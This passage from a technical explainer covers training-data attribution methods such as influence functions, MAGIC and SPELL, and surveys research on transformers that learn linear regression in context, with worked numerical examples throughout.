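| x = 0 | 0.7 | 1.290 | 1.500 |
| x = 1 | 0.3 | 1.210 | 1.214 |
| x = 2 | 0.3 | 1.310 | 1.357 |
| x = 3 | 0.7 | 0.990 | 0.500 |

For the last data point, the influence function estimates a drop of 0.21, but the true drop is 0.70. It also ranks the points in the wrong order. By its estimate, the point at x = 2 matters more than the one at x = 0, but removing the point at x = 0 changes the slope almost twice as much.

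The error arises because the derivative treats the curvature of the loss as fixed. The last point contributes much of that curvature, so the line moves more easily as the point loses weight. Removing a fraction ε of the point's weight lowers the slope by exactly 0.21ε/(1 − 0.7ε). Removing the first half lowers it by 0.16, and removing the second half lowers it by another 0.54.

### Models with many parameters

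Leverages average p/n, so the missing factor is close to one when observations far outnumber features, but it matters when the two numbers are similar. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) restores the factor by using the Hessian of the loss without the removed example. For OLS, this gives exactly the same result as refitting without that example. For logistic regression, it divides each influence by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is a version of the leverage that also depends on the predicted probability, so the correction takes almost no extra computation.

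Tests of the rescaled influence function used logistic regressions for images, emails and sounds, with 512 to 3,294 features and 1,600 to 9,600 examples, and removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training data. The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the effect of removal, while the rescaled one closely matched the results of refitting. A strong penalty on the coefficients made the two estimates nearly equal, because it lowers every example's leverage.

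Both methods estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing each member alone. This works only if the members do not affect each other's influence much. For example, removing the points at x = 2 and x = 3 together gives an exact slope of 1.0. Summing the ordinary influences gives an estimate of 1.10, while summing the rescaled ones gives 0.66, which is less accurate. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that their estimate for a group is accurate under conditions that limit such interactions. They expect the interactions to be weak in high dimensions, where different examples tend to point in nearly perpendicular directions.

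Neither version helps when a linear model fits the training data exactly, because every influence is then zero and the rescaled version becomes 0/0. Yet in the earlier example with two observations and three features, removing the second observation changed the prediction for that observation from 3 to 2. The derivative is correctly zero, because the minimum-norm fit is the same for any positive weight on that observation, and the prediction jumps only when the weight reaches zero.

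### Influence functions in neural networks

The derivation of the influence function needs three assumptions that networks usually violate:

1. The parameters are at a minimum of the loss. Training often stops before that.
2. The loss curves upwards in every direction, so that H has an inverse. Networks have directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards.
3. There is only one minimum, so a removal shifts the solution slightly. A network trained again from a new start may end at a different solution altogether.

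Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, extended the method to neural networks. They used Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient, to avoid inverting the Hessian directly. They also added a small constant, called damping, to the curvature so that the inverse would exist. Their estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a logistic regression on handwritten digits. The estimates also tracked the real changes for a small network, but Koh and Liang measured those changes by continuing training from the existing parameters rather than retraining from scratch.

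Later studies found much worse agreement, and Bae, Ng and colleagues explained why in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They deleted random training images one at a time and retrained five kinds of network from scratch. The correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. These figures are rough because they rest on only about 20 deletions per network, but they give no sign that the estimates were useful predictions.

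The estimates agreed much better with what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. To compute it, they start from the trained network and raise its loss on one example, while penalising changes in its parameters and in its predictions on the training data. For OLS without damping, this procedure gives exactly the coefficients of a refit without the example, but in a network the two results differ.

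Bae and colleagues argue that their quantity is sometimes the more useful one. If training stopped early, a retrained network may differ mostly because it trained for longer, not because an example is missing. They also note that finding mislabelled examples does not require an exact forecast of retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same interpretation and kind of damped approximation for language models.

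### One run or the average of many

Retraining a network on the same data gives a different model because of random choices such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples. *f-INE* (2025) shows that the scores from three common attribution methods, including influence functions, become inconsistent when only the order of the data changes.

Despite this, there are two ways to define an example's effect. Average attribution measures how the prediction would change on average over new training runs if the example were removed. Single-model attribution measures how this specific model would have differed if the example had been missing and every random choice had stayed the same.

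Variation between training runs limits how accurately a method can forecast the output of a newly trained model. The expected squared error is the squared distance between the forecast and the average output, plus the variance of the output between runs. Even complete knowledge of the data cannot remove this variance. It is zero in the single-model setting, where the data completely determine the output, as they do in OLS.

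### Differentiating through the training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) trace a single model's predictions to its training examples by differentiating through the whole training run. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the trained model is a deterministic function of the weights on the training examples. They can compute this function's derivative without inverting the Hessian or assuming that training reached a minimum of the loss.

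Two steps of gradient descent show how it works. Take the model f(x) = bx and the points (1, 1) and (2, 3), start at b = 0, and at each step add

0.1 × Σ wᵢxᵢ(yᵢ − bxᵢ),

where both weights wᵢ are 1. The coefficient becomes 0.7 and then 1.05. After the first step, its derivative with respect to the weight of the second point is 0.6. The second step halves this to 0.3, because a larger b leaves smaller residuals to correct, and adds a new contribution of 0.32. The final derivative is 0.62.

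The method therefore predicts that removing the second point lowers b by 0.62. Repeating the two steps without the point gives b = 0.19, a drop of 0.86. The ordinary influence function assumes that training converged at b = 1.05 and predicts a drop of only 0.36. The exact derivative gives a closer estimate, but it is still a linear approximation to the effect of removing the point.

This calculation runs forward and gives the effect of one example on all the model's predictions. MAGIC instead works backward from one prediction and finds the effect of every example on it in a single pass. The backward pass uses the parameters from every training step in reverse order. Storing them all would take too much memory, so the algorithm saves the parameters from only a few steps and recomputes the rest as needed.

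Ilyas and Engstrom evaluated MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining with the same random choices, and computing the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses on a test case. The linear datamodeling score is the average of this correlation over test cases. With 1 per cent of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a ResNet-9, a small image classifier, while earlier methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also about the right size, while those of the other methods were off by orders of magnitude.

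Part of the gap may come from testing the methods on a single training run. At least one of the competing methods averages over several models, so it has little chance of predicting what is peculiar to one run. The scores also fall as more training examples are removed, clearly so at 20 per cent, because the derivative describes only the effect of small changes to the full dataset.

Because the random choices are fixed, the result applies to only one model. An analyst can repeat the calculation with several seeds to estimate the average across models, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of seeds. The method also requires smooth training, in which a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth and must be modified. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting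 point, but the method then cannot attribute anything to the data from those steps.

### Many predictions at lower cost

Each prediction needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. For one prediction of the ResNet-9, this takes about 15 minutes on a single processor, which is much faster than the competing methods. For thousands of predictions, it is much slower than those methods, because their running time hardly grows with the number of predictions.

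*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by combining predictions. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can compute the influences on any weighted sum of test losses. The paper's method, SPELL, chooses a few such sums and estimates the influences on each prediction from the results. The table gives the linear datamodeling scores for 500 predictions with 1 per cent of the data removed.

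| Method | Backward passes | ResNet-9 | Small language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 predictions, others estimated from them | 50 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL does better than the alternatives when only a few passes are possible, but with a fifth of the passes it still reaches only about half of MAGIC's score. Someone who wants to explain a few particular predictions is better off computing the training examples' influence on them exactly.

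A second method in the same work, MAGE, comes close to the smallest possible total error across all the influences. With 100 passes for the ResNet-9, its error was 16 per cent of the influences' overall size, yet its datamodeling score was only 0.34. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other because a few predictions have very large influences and dominate the total error, while the datamodeling score counts all predictions equally.

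### Where the derivative stops working

The first tests of MAGIC on language models looked at fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and half was arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal instructions and computer code. The training problems required multiplying and then adding, while the 200 test problems required adding first.

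The calculation failed for a model with 86 million parameters and 30,518 training steps. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with each step back through training, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run. Almost half of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the size of the derivative made the scores finite, but their results in two runs, 0.22 and 0.17, were indistinguishable from chance.

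Attribution worked over short stretches of training. Scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 over the 100 steps that followed saved versions of a model with 152 million parameters. In the smaller model, a stretch of 400 steps scored −0.08, but the researchers had also changed the number of examples per step, so the length may not be the only cause of the low score.

Even accurate scores did not carry over to other runs. When the researchers changed the seed, the optimizer or the number of examples per step, scores for the same pieces of text had a rank correlation of at most 0.09 between runs. The patterns for whole formats, however, were stable. Worked examples and arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among the most influential pieces as in the training data, but they were over-represented among both the harmful and the helpful pieces.

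Deleting a whole format tests more directly whether it helps. After the researchers deleted the worked examples and trained further, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Without the arithmetic facts it solved 126, and deleting either of the other formats made little difference. The test problems had the same layout as the worked examples, so the model may have needed those examples for the layout as much as for the arithmetic.

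A training example's effect on a prediction can also change during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network on the properties of animals and plants. At first, the example "dog" improved the network's predictions for "sparrow", because the network was learning to separate animals from plants. Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, "dog" made those predictions worse. Retraining without "dog" confirmed this change of sign, which a single score per example, computed at the end of training, cannot show.

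### A controlled test on language models

Influence scores are hard to check because researchers rarely know which training texts a language model needed for a given ability. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) addressed this by removing chosen sentences from the training text. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words and word pieces). They also trained comparison models on the same text without the sentences that contained a chosen pattern or fact, drawn from four grammatical patterns and a set of facts. They then selected test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and checked whether the most influential sentences included the kind they had removed.

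Each grammatical item was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the incorrect "The boy hurt herself". The main ranking subtracted a training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one. Three methods supplied the influences, and they differ in how they treat the Hessian:

- GradSim ignores it and compares gradients directly.
- TrackStar approximates it by the average products of gradient entries.
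- K-FAC approximates it layer by layer, with two smaller matrices for each layer.

The baseline was BM25, a standard text-search method that scores sentences by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the removed kind, for the best influence method and the largest models.

| Setting | Best influence method | Text search |
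|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | At most 51% | About equal |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | At most 51% | Lower |
| "Himself" or "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

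K-FAC worked best for all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar worked best for facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest. Approximating the curvature therefore seems worthwhile, as we would expect from the linear case.

The comparison with text search depends heavily on how it is designed. The two versions of a "himself" sentence differ only in that word, so a search for the difference is bound to find sentences that contain it. For facts, the two versions differ only in the answer, so a search for "Paris is in France" minus "Paris is in Germany" matches "France" but not "Paris". When the researchers ranked training examples by the correct sentence alone, text search did much better on facts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations also gave conflicting results on whether text search beats gradient-based methods.

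The filter for facts was also less effective than the filters for grammar. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, so only 52 facts in one model and 261 in the other qualified for the test. Among the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for Wikipedia facts, 19 per cent mentioned both parts of the fact and 66 per cent mentioned only one. The models may have learned partly from sentences that mention only one part, for instance by picking up which answers are common. All results come from a single seed.

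A sentence can help a model learn a grammatical pattern that the sentence doesn't contain. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no "himself", but it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such sentences in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern, about 2.5 per cent of the training text, and retrained the model. For every pattern and from all five starting points, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences selected by text search lowered accuracy less than removing the most influential ones.

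This result shows that low percentages in the controlled test do not necessarily mean the influence scores were wrong. It also shows that influence functions can find groups of sentences that matter after complete retraining, even though they predict the effect of single deletions poorly. Dai and colleagues aggregated over hundreds of test items and tens of thousands of sentences, so errors in individual scores could cancel out.

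### Which causal claim carries over

In OLS, removing the last of the four points would change the prediction at x = 3 from 4.3 to 2.67. This claim needs no further detail because the data determine the fit. For a network, we also have to specify the training run. If the random choices are fixed and training is smooth, the derivative of a prediction with respect to an example's weight is as well defined as in OLS, and in cases confirmed by retraining, it accurately predicts the effect of small removals. Unlike in OLS, this derivative depends on every step of training, not just the final model.

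This sense suits someone investigating why one deployed model made a particular mistake, but not a company that wants to pay authors for the value of their texts, an application that Sindlinger and colleagues mention. If the rankings of individual texts change with the seed as they did in the arithmetic experiment, the payments would depend largely on chance.

A payment scheme would need an example's average effect over many training runs, but even that average can miss the example's effect on how much predictions vary between runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of models and study how removing an example changes the whole distribution. In one of their regressions, removing a certain point hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more from run to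 run, so the point would seem unimportant if judged by the average alone.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) adds a case in which fixing the random seed is not enough to define the effect of removing a training example. If a system's behaviour affects which data it receives next, removing one example also changes the later examples, so the removal has no single effect until the analyst decides whether to count those changes.

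## A transformer trained to perform linear regression

Nobody knows the right rule for classifying images, so it is hard to say how much of OLS carries over to a network that does this task. Researchers have therefore also trained networks on a task where OLS is the right rule. They use transformers, the networks behind large language models, which can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without changing their weights. This is called in-context learning.

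In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on prompts made of numbers instead of words. Each prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, all from one randomly drawn linear function, followed by a new x whose y the network has to predict. Training adjusts the weights to predict well across millions of such functions. The weights then stay fixed, and the network has to infer each new function from the prompt alone.

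If a transformer trained on linear regression predicts as accurately as OLS, saying that it "performs OLS" could mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence. Some setting of a transformer's weights may compute the OLS prediction. The trained transformer may predict what OLS would predict on prompts like those in its training. Or the trained transformer may carry out the OLS calculation internally.

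### Matching least squares on familiar prompts

Garg and colleagues used 20 features, drew inputs and coefficients from standard normal distributions, and added no noise. They divided the squared error by 20, so a rule that always predicts zero has an error of 1. With 20 examples, OLS recovers the function exactly, while their transformer had an error of 0.02. With 40 examples, its error was 0.0006. Memorization cannot explain this accuracy, because even the best match for a new prompt among the 32 million coefficient vectors in the training prompts would give an error of about 0.2.

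With fewer examples than features, the transformer's predictions follow the minimum-norm solution. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found the same in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, using eight features. For almost any number of examples, the scaled squared difference between their transformer's predictions and those of OLS was below 0.01. They suggest that the transformer follows the minimum-norm solution because the coefficients of its training functions centre on zero. The average of all such functions that fit a prompt is the minimum-norm one.

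The match with OLS therefore depends on the training prompts. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise with variance σ² and drew the coefficients with variance τ², the transformer came closest to ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ², which has the lowest expected error for such data. The network of Garg and colleagues, trained without noise, instead followed OLS on noisy prompts, except near 20 examples, and showed the same double-descent curve as OLS. The match also depends on the number of layers. On noise-free prompts, one-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent but did not match it well. Networks with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched OLS.

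### How a transformer can compute the estimate

With one feature and no constant, the OLS coefficient from two examples is

(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) / (x₁² + x₂²).

For the points (1, 1) and (2, 3), the least-squares slope of a line through the origin is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², or 7/5 = 1.4, and the prediction at x = 3 is 4.2. The two sums suit a transformer because attention multiplies pairs of entries and adds up the results over the examples. Most constructions use linear attention, which omits the softmax that makes attention weights positive and sum to 1. The division is harder, and the competing accounts of in-context regression differ mainly in how they handle it.

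Gradient descent finds the coefficient without dividing. Starting from zero, as in the MAGIC example with the same two points, each step of size 0.1 halves the coefficient's distance from 1.4. One layer of linear attention can perform one step. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, describes work by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues in which trained transformers approximated this procedure. After one step, the prediction at a new x is 0.1 × (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) × x, which the network can compute as a weighted sum of outcomes without working out the coefficient separately. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) makes this last point about most earlier studies.

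Kwangjun Ahn and colleagues showed that the best one-layer linear transformer takes a single gradient step fitted to the training inputs. With one feature, it divides by a fixed number instead of x₁² + x₂². For noise-free prompts with two standard normal inputs, the best fixed number is 4, which gives 1.75 here instead of 1.4. For 50 examples, the best number is 52 and the true sum of squares is typically within about 10 of 50, so the approximation improves with longer prompts. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) applies a similar layer to polynomials. The transformer's early layers compute the powers of x, and its last layer approaches the OLS fit only as the number of examples grows. Ott shows that the best step can also depend on prompt length. With two features and two layers that share their weights, the best step only rescales the gradient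 when prompts have fewer than 15 examples, but also rotates it when they are longer.

Akyürek and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers can update a ridge solution to include one more example. Stacking such layers gives the full ridge estimate, which is 7/(5 + λ) here. Their construction does divide, using layer normalization, a standard operation that shifts a list of numbers to mean zero and divides it by its standard deviation.

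Normalization can approximate division when the denominator dominates the standard deviation. For example, 7/5 can be computed from the list (5, 0.07, −0.07, −5), which contains the denominator, the numerator divided by 100, and the negatives of both. The list's standard deviation is 3.536, almost exactly 5/√2. Normalization turns 0.07 into 0.0198, and multiplying by the fixed number 100/√2 gives 1.3999, close to the exact value of 1.4.

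The result is never exact, and it can be far off. If the outcomes were 100 times as large, the list would be (5, 7, −7, −5), and the same weights would give a coefficient of 81.4 instead of 140. A smaller reduced numerator would fix this case, but however small it was, large enough outcomes would make the approximation inaccurate again.

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026) uses the same trick to fit a line with an intercept. The network has two layers and represents each position with only four numbers. The first layer computes the means of x and y and subtracts them. The second computes the covariance of x and y and divides it by the variance of x.

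The prompt gives the new x a placeholder outcome of zero. In the two-point example, unless the network excludes it, the new x counts as a third observation at (3, 0), which raises the sum of squares to 14 and lowers the coefficient to 0.5. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) describes an earlier construction that relied on long prompts to make this effect negligible. The later construction masks the new x out of the sums.

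### Looking for OLS inside trained networks

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may produce different ones. Hagiwara trained ten networks with this two-layer design on prompts of 50 examples, with the OLS predictions as targets and a penalty that pushes unneeded output weights to zero. If a network uses layer normalization to divide by the variance of x, the reciprocal of that variance and the reciprocal of the normalization's standard deviation should be strongly correlated across prompts. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in only two of the ten networks, yet nine of the ten had a squared error of about 0.0003 or less. In the earlier experiment, the most accurate network had a correlation of 0.51. Networks with very similar predictions seem to compute them in different ways.

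The most accurate network in the later experiment had a correlation of 0.97. Hagiwara regressed its output on nine candidate quantities and a constant. The three terms of the OLS formula had coefficients within 0.003 of their correct values, and the other coefficients were close to zero. Internally, however, the network split the calculation between positions in a way that the construction does not, with extra terms that cancelled at the end. Hagiwara still regards the construction as valid, because different weights in linear attention can produce the same output. But we learn less about what the network does as more internal arrangements count as the same construction.

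Accurate predictions don't settle the question either. Four steps of gradient descent with the best step size had a squared error of 0.000061 relative to OLS, compared with 0.000058 for this network. Hagiwara suspects that two layers can't perform enough gradient steps, which would favour the closed-form account, but only for networks this small. Akyürek and colleagues found a similar mismatch between construction and training. Their ridge construction needs more than p² numbers per position, which means more than 64 for eight features, but trained networks came close to ridge regression with 16.

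Probes test more directly whether a network contains the OLS coefficients. A linear probe is a regression that predicts a quantity from the network's internal activations across many prompts. Akyürek and colleagues probed a transformer trained on four features for the vector X′y and for the OLS coefficients. They recovered X′y accurately from around layer 7 and the coefficients from around layer 12, which is the order in which OLS would compute them. But a small neural network worked better as a probe than a linear one, so the transformer encodes these quantities nonlinearly, unlike the constructions. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) also reports a nonlinear encoding, for prompts with one feature and one example. Certain pairs of neurons encoded the slope, but no single neuron determined it.

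A nonlinear probe might compute the coefficients itself rather than find them in the activations, because the prompt determines them. With one example the slope is y/x, and a flexible enough probe could do this division using activations that merely store x and y. One control is to apply the same probe to the raw inputs, as *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) does. Akyürek and colleagues found that their probes did poorly on the input layer, so the later layers must have done some of the computation.

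They also trained a second transformer on prompts whose coefficients were always 1, so it had nothing to learn from the examples. When they gave it prompts with random coefficients, the probes did much worse. The probes must also be tested on new prompts, because a linear probe with more activations than training prompts can fit any target exactly on those prompts.

None of these controls shows that the network uses the information the probe decodes. A stronger test would change the activations until the slope the probe decodes rises from 1.4 to 2, then check whether the network's prediction at x = 3 rises from 4.2 to 6. The probe's weights are a poor guide to which activations matter, because a large weight may only cancel noise, as it did for the second sensor. Zhao's open problems include whether interpretability methods can certify that a model contains a particular in-context algorithm.

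### Prompts unlike those in training

In prompts with 40 examples, Garg and colleagues multiplied either the coefficients or the inputs by a constant. Either change multiplies every outcome by that constant, and OLS would still make no error. The last column is based on the assumption that the researchers still divided the squared error by 20.

| Multiplied by | Error, coefficients scaled | Error, inputs scaled | Error of always predicting zero |
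|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 | 9 |

The transformer performed well with larger or smaller coefficients but much worse with rescaled inputs. When the inputs were a third of their usual size, it did worse than a rule that ignores the prompt.

Gradient descent with a fixed step size is sensitive in a similar way. For the points (1, 1) and (2, 3), each step multiplies the distance to the OLS coefficient by 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Doubling the inputs raises the sum of squares to 20 and the factor becomes −1, so the coefficient jumps back and forth forever. Tripling them gives −3.5, and the error grows with every step. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) derives a formula for networks that have learned such steps for one kind of input. With one feature and L layers, the squared error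 is proportional to

v′(1 − v′/v)²ᴸ,

where v is the variance of the inputs in training and v′ their variance in the new prompts. If the variance triples, every additional layer multiplies the squared error by four. Tripling the inputs raises the variance ninefold, and the factor per layer is then 64. The transformer of Garg and colleagues has 12 layers and its error did not explode like this, so it cannot be following the fixed-step rule in its pure form.

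Other changes reduced accuracy less. When all the examples had the same pattern of signs and the new input did not, the error with 40 examples was 0.004. When the features had very unequal variances, the transformer matched OLS for the first ten examples but then stopped improving. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) tested the same pretrained network on inputs with three times the usual variance and found that adding examples could raise the error. Adjusting how sharply attention concentrates on individual examples reduced this problem.

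Unfamiliar coefficients can also increase a transformer's errors. In *SSA* (2025), errors rose sharply when the test functions had a wider range of coefficients than the training functions. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers only on coefficient vectors within a certain angle of a fixed direction. Transformers with two, three and ten layers handled the remaining directions only once this angle reached about 120 degrees, although 90 degrees already covers half of all directions.

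Training on more varied prompts may help. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* proposes randomly rotating the covariance of the inputs from prompt to prompt so that the network learns a more general procedure. According to *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026), there is still no general theory of how in-context learning behaves under such shifts.

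### Guarantees that the match does not provide

The algebraic guarantees of OLS hold for every dataset, whereas the transformer matches OLS only on average, over prompts like those in its training. Multiplying all inputs and outcomes by three only changes the units, and it triples an OLS prediction but need not triple the transformer's. An OLS prediction is also a weighted sum of the outcomes, with weights that depend only on the features, and the order of the examples does not affect it. Nothing in a transformer's design enforces either property, so there is no basis for applying the leverage formula to it.

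The structural guarantee of one slope per feature holds only approximately. Garg and colleagues moved the new input along random directions and found that the predictions followed the correct line at ordinary distances from zero but diverged from it farther out. Akyürek and colleagues fitted a linear function to their transformer's predictions for many new inputs after the same examples. The fit gradually became good as the number of examples approached the number of features. So when the prompt contains few examples, coefficients do not fully describe the transformer, even when its predictions are close to the minimum-norm solution.

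Unbiasedness fails for a different reason. A network trained on noisy prompts behaves like ridge regression, whose estimates are biased for almost any particular function, so the Gauss-Markov theorem does not apply. Its estimates are biased towards coefficients that were common in training, and the bias may be serious for a function with unusually large coefficients.

An analyst can find the exact effect of an example in the prompt by deleting it and running the network again, which is a practical substitute for one of the guarantees of OLS. The weights stay fixed, so this avoids the random choices in training that complicate data attribution in other networks. Measuring the effect of one of the millions of training prompts, however, would still require retraining the network.
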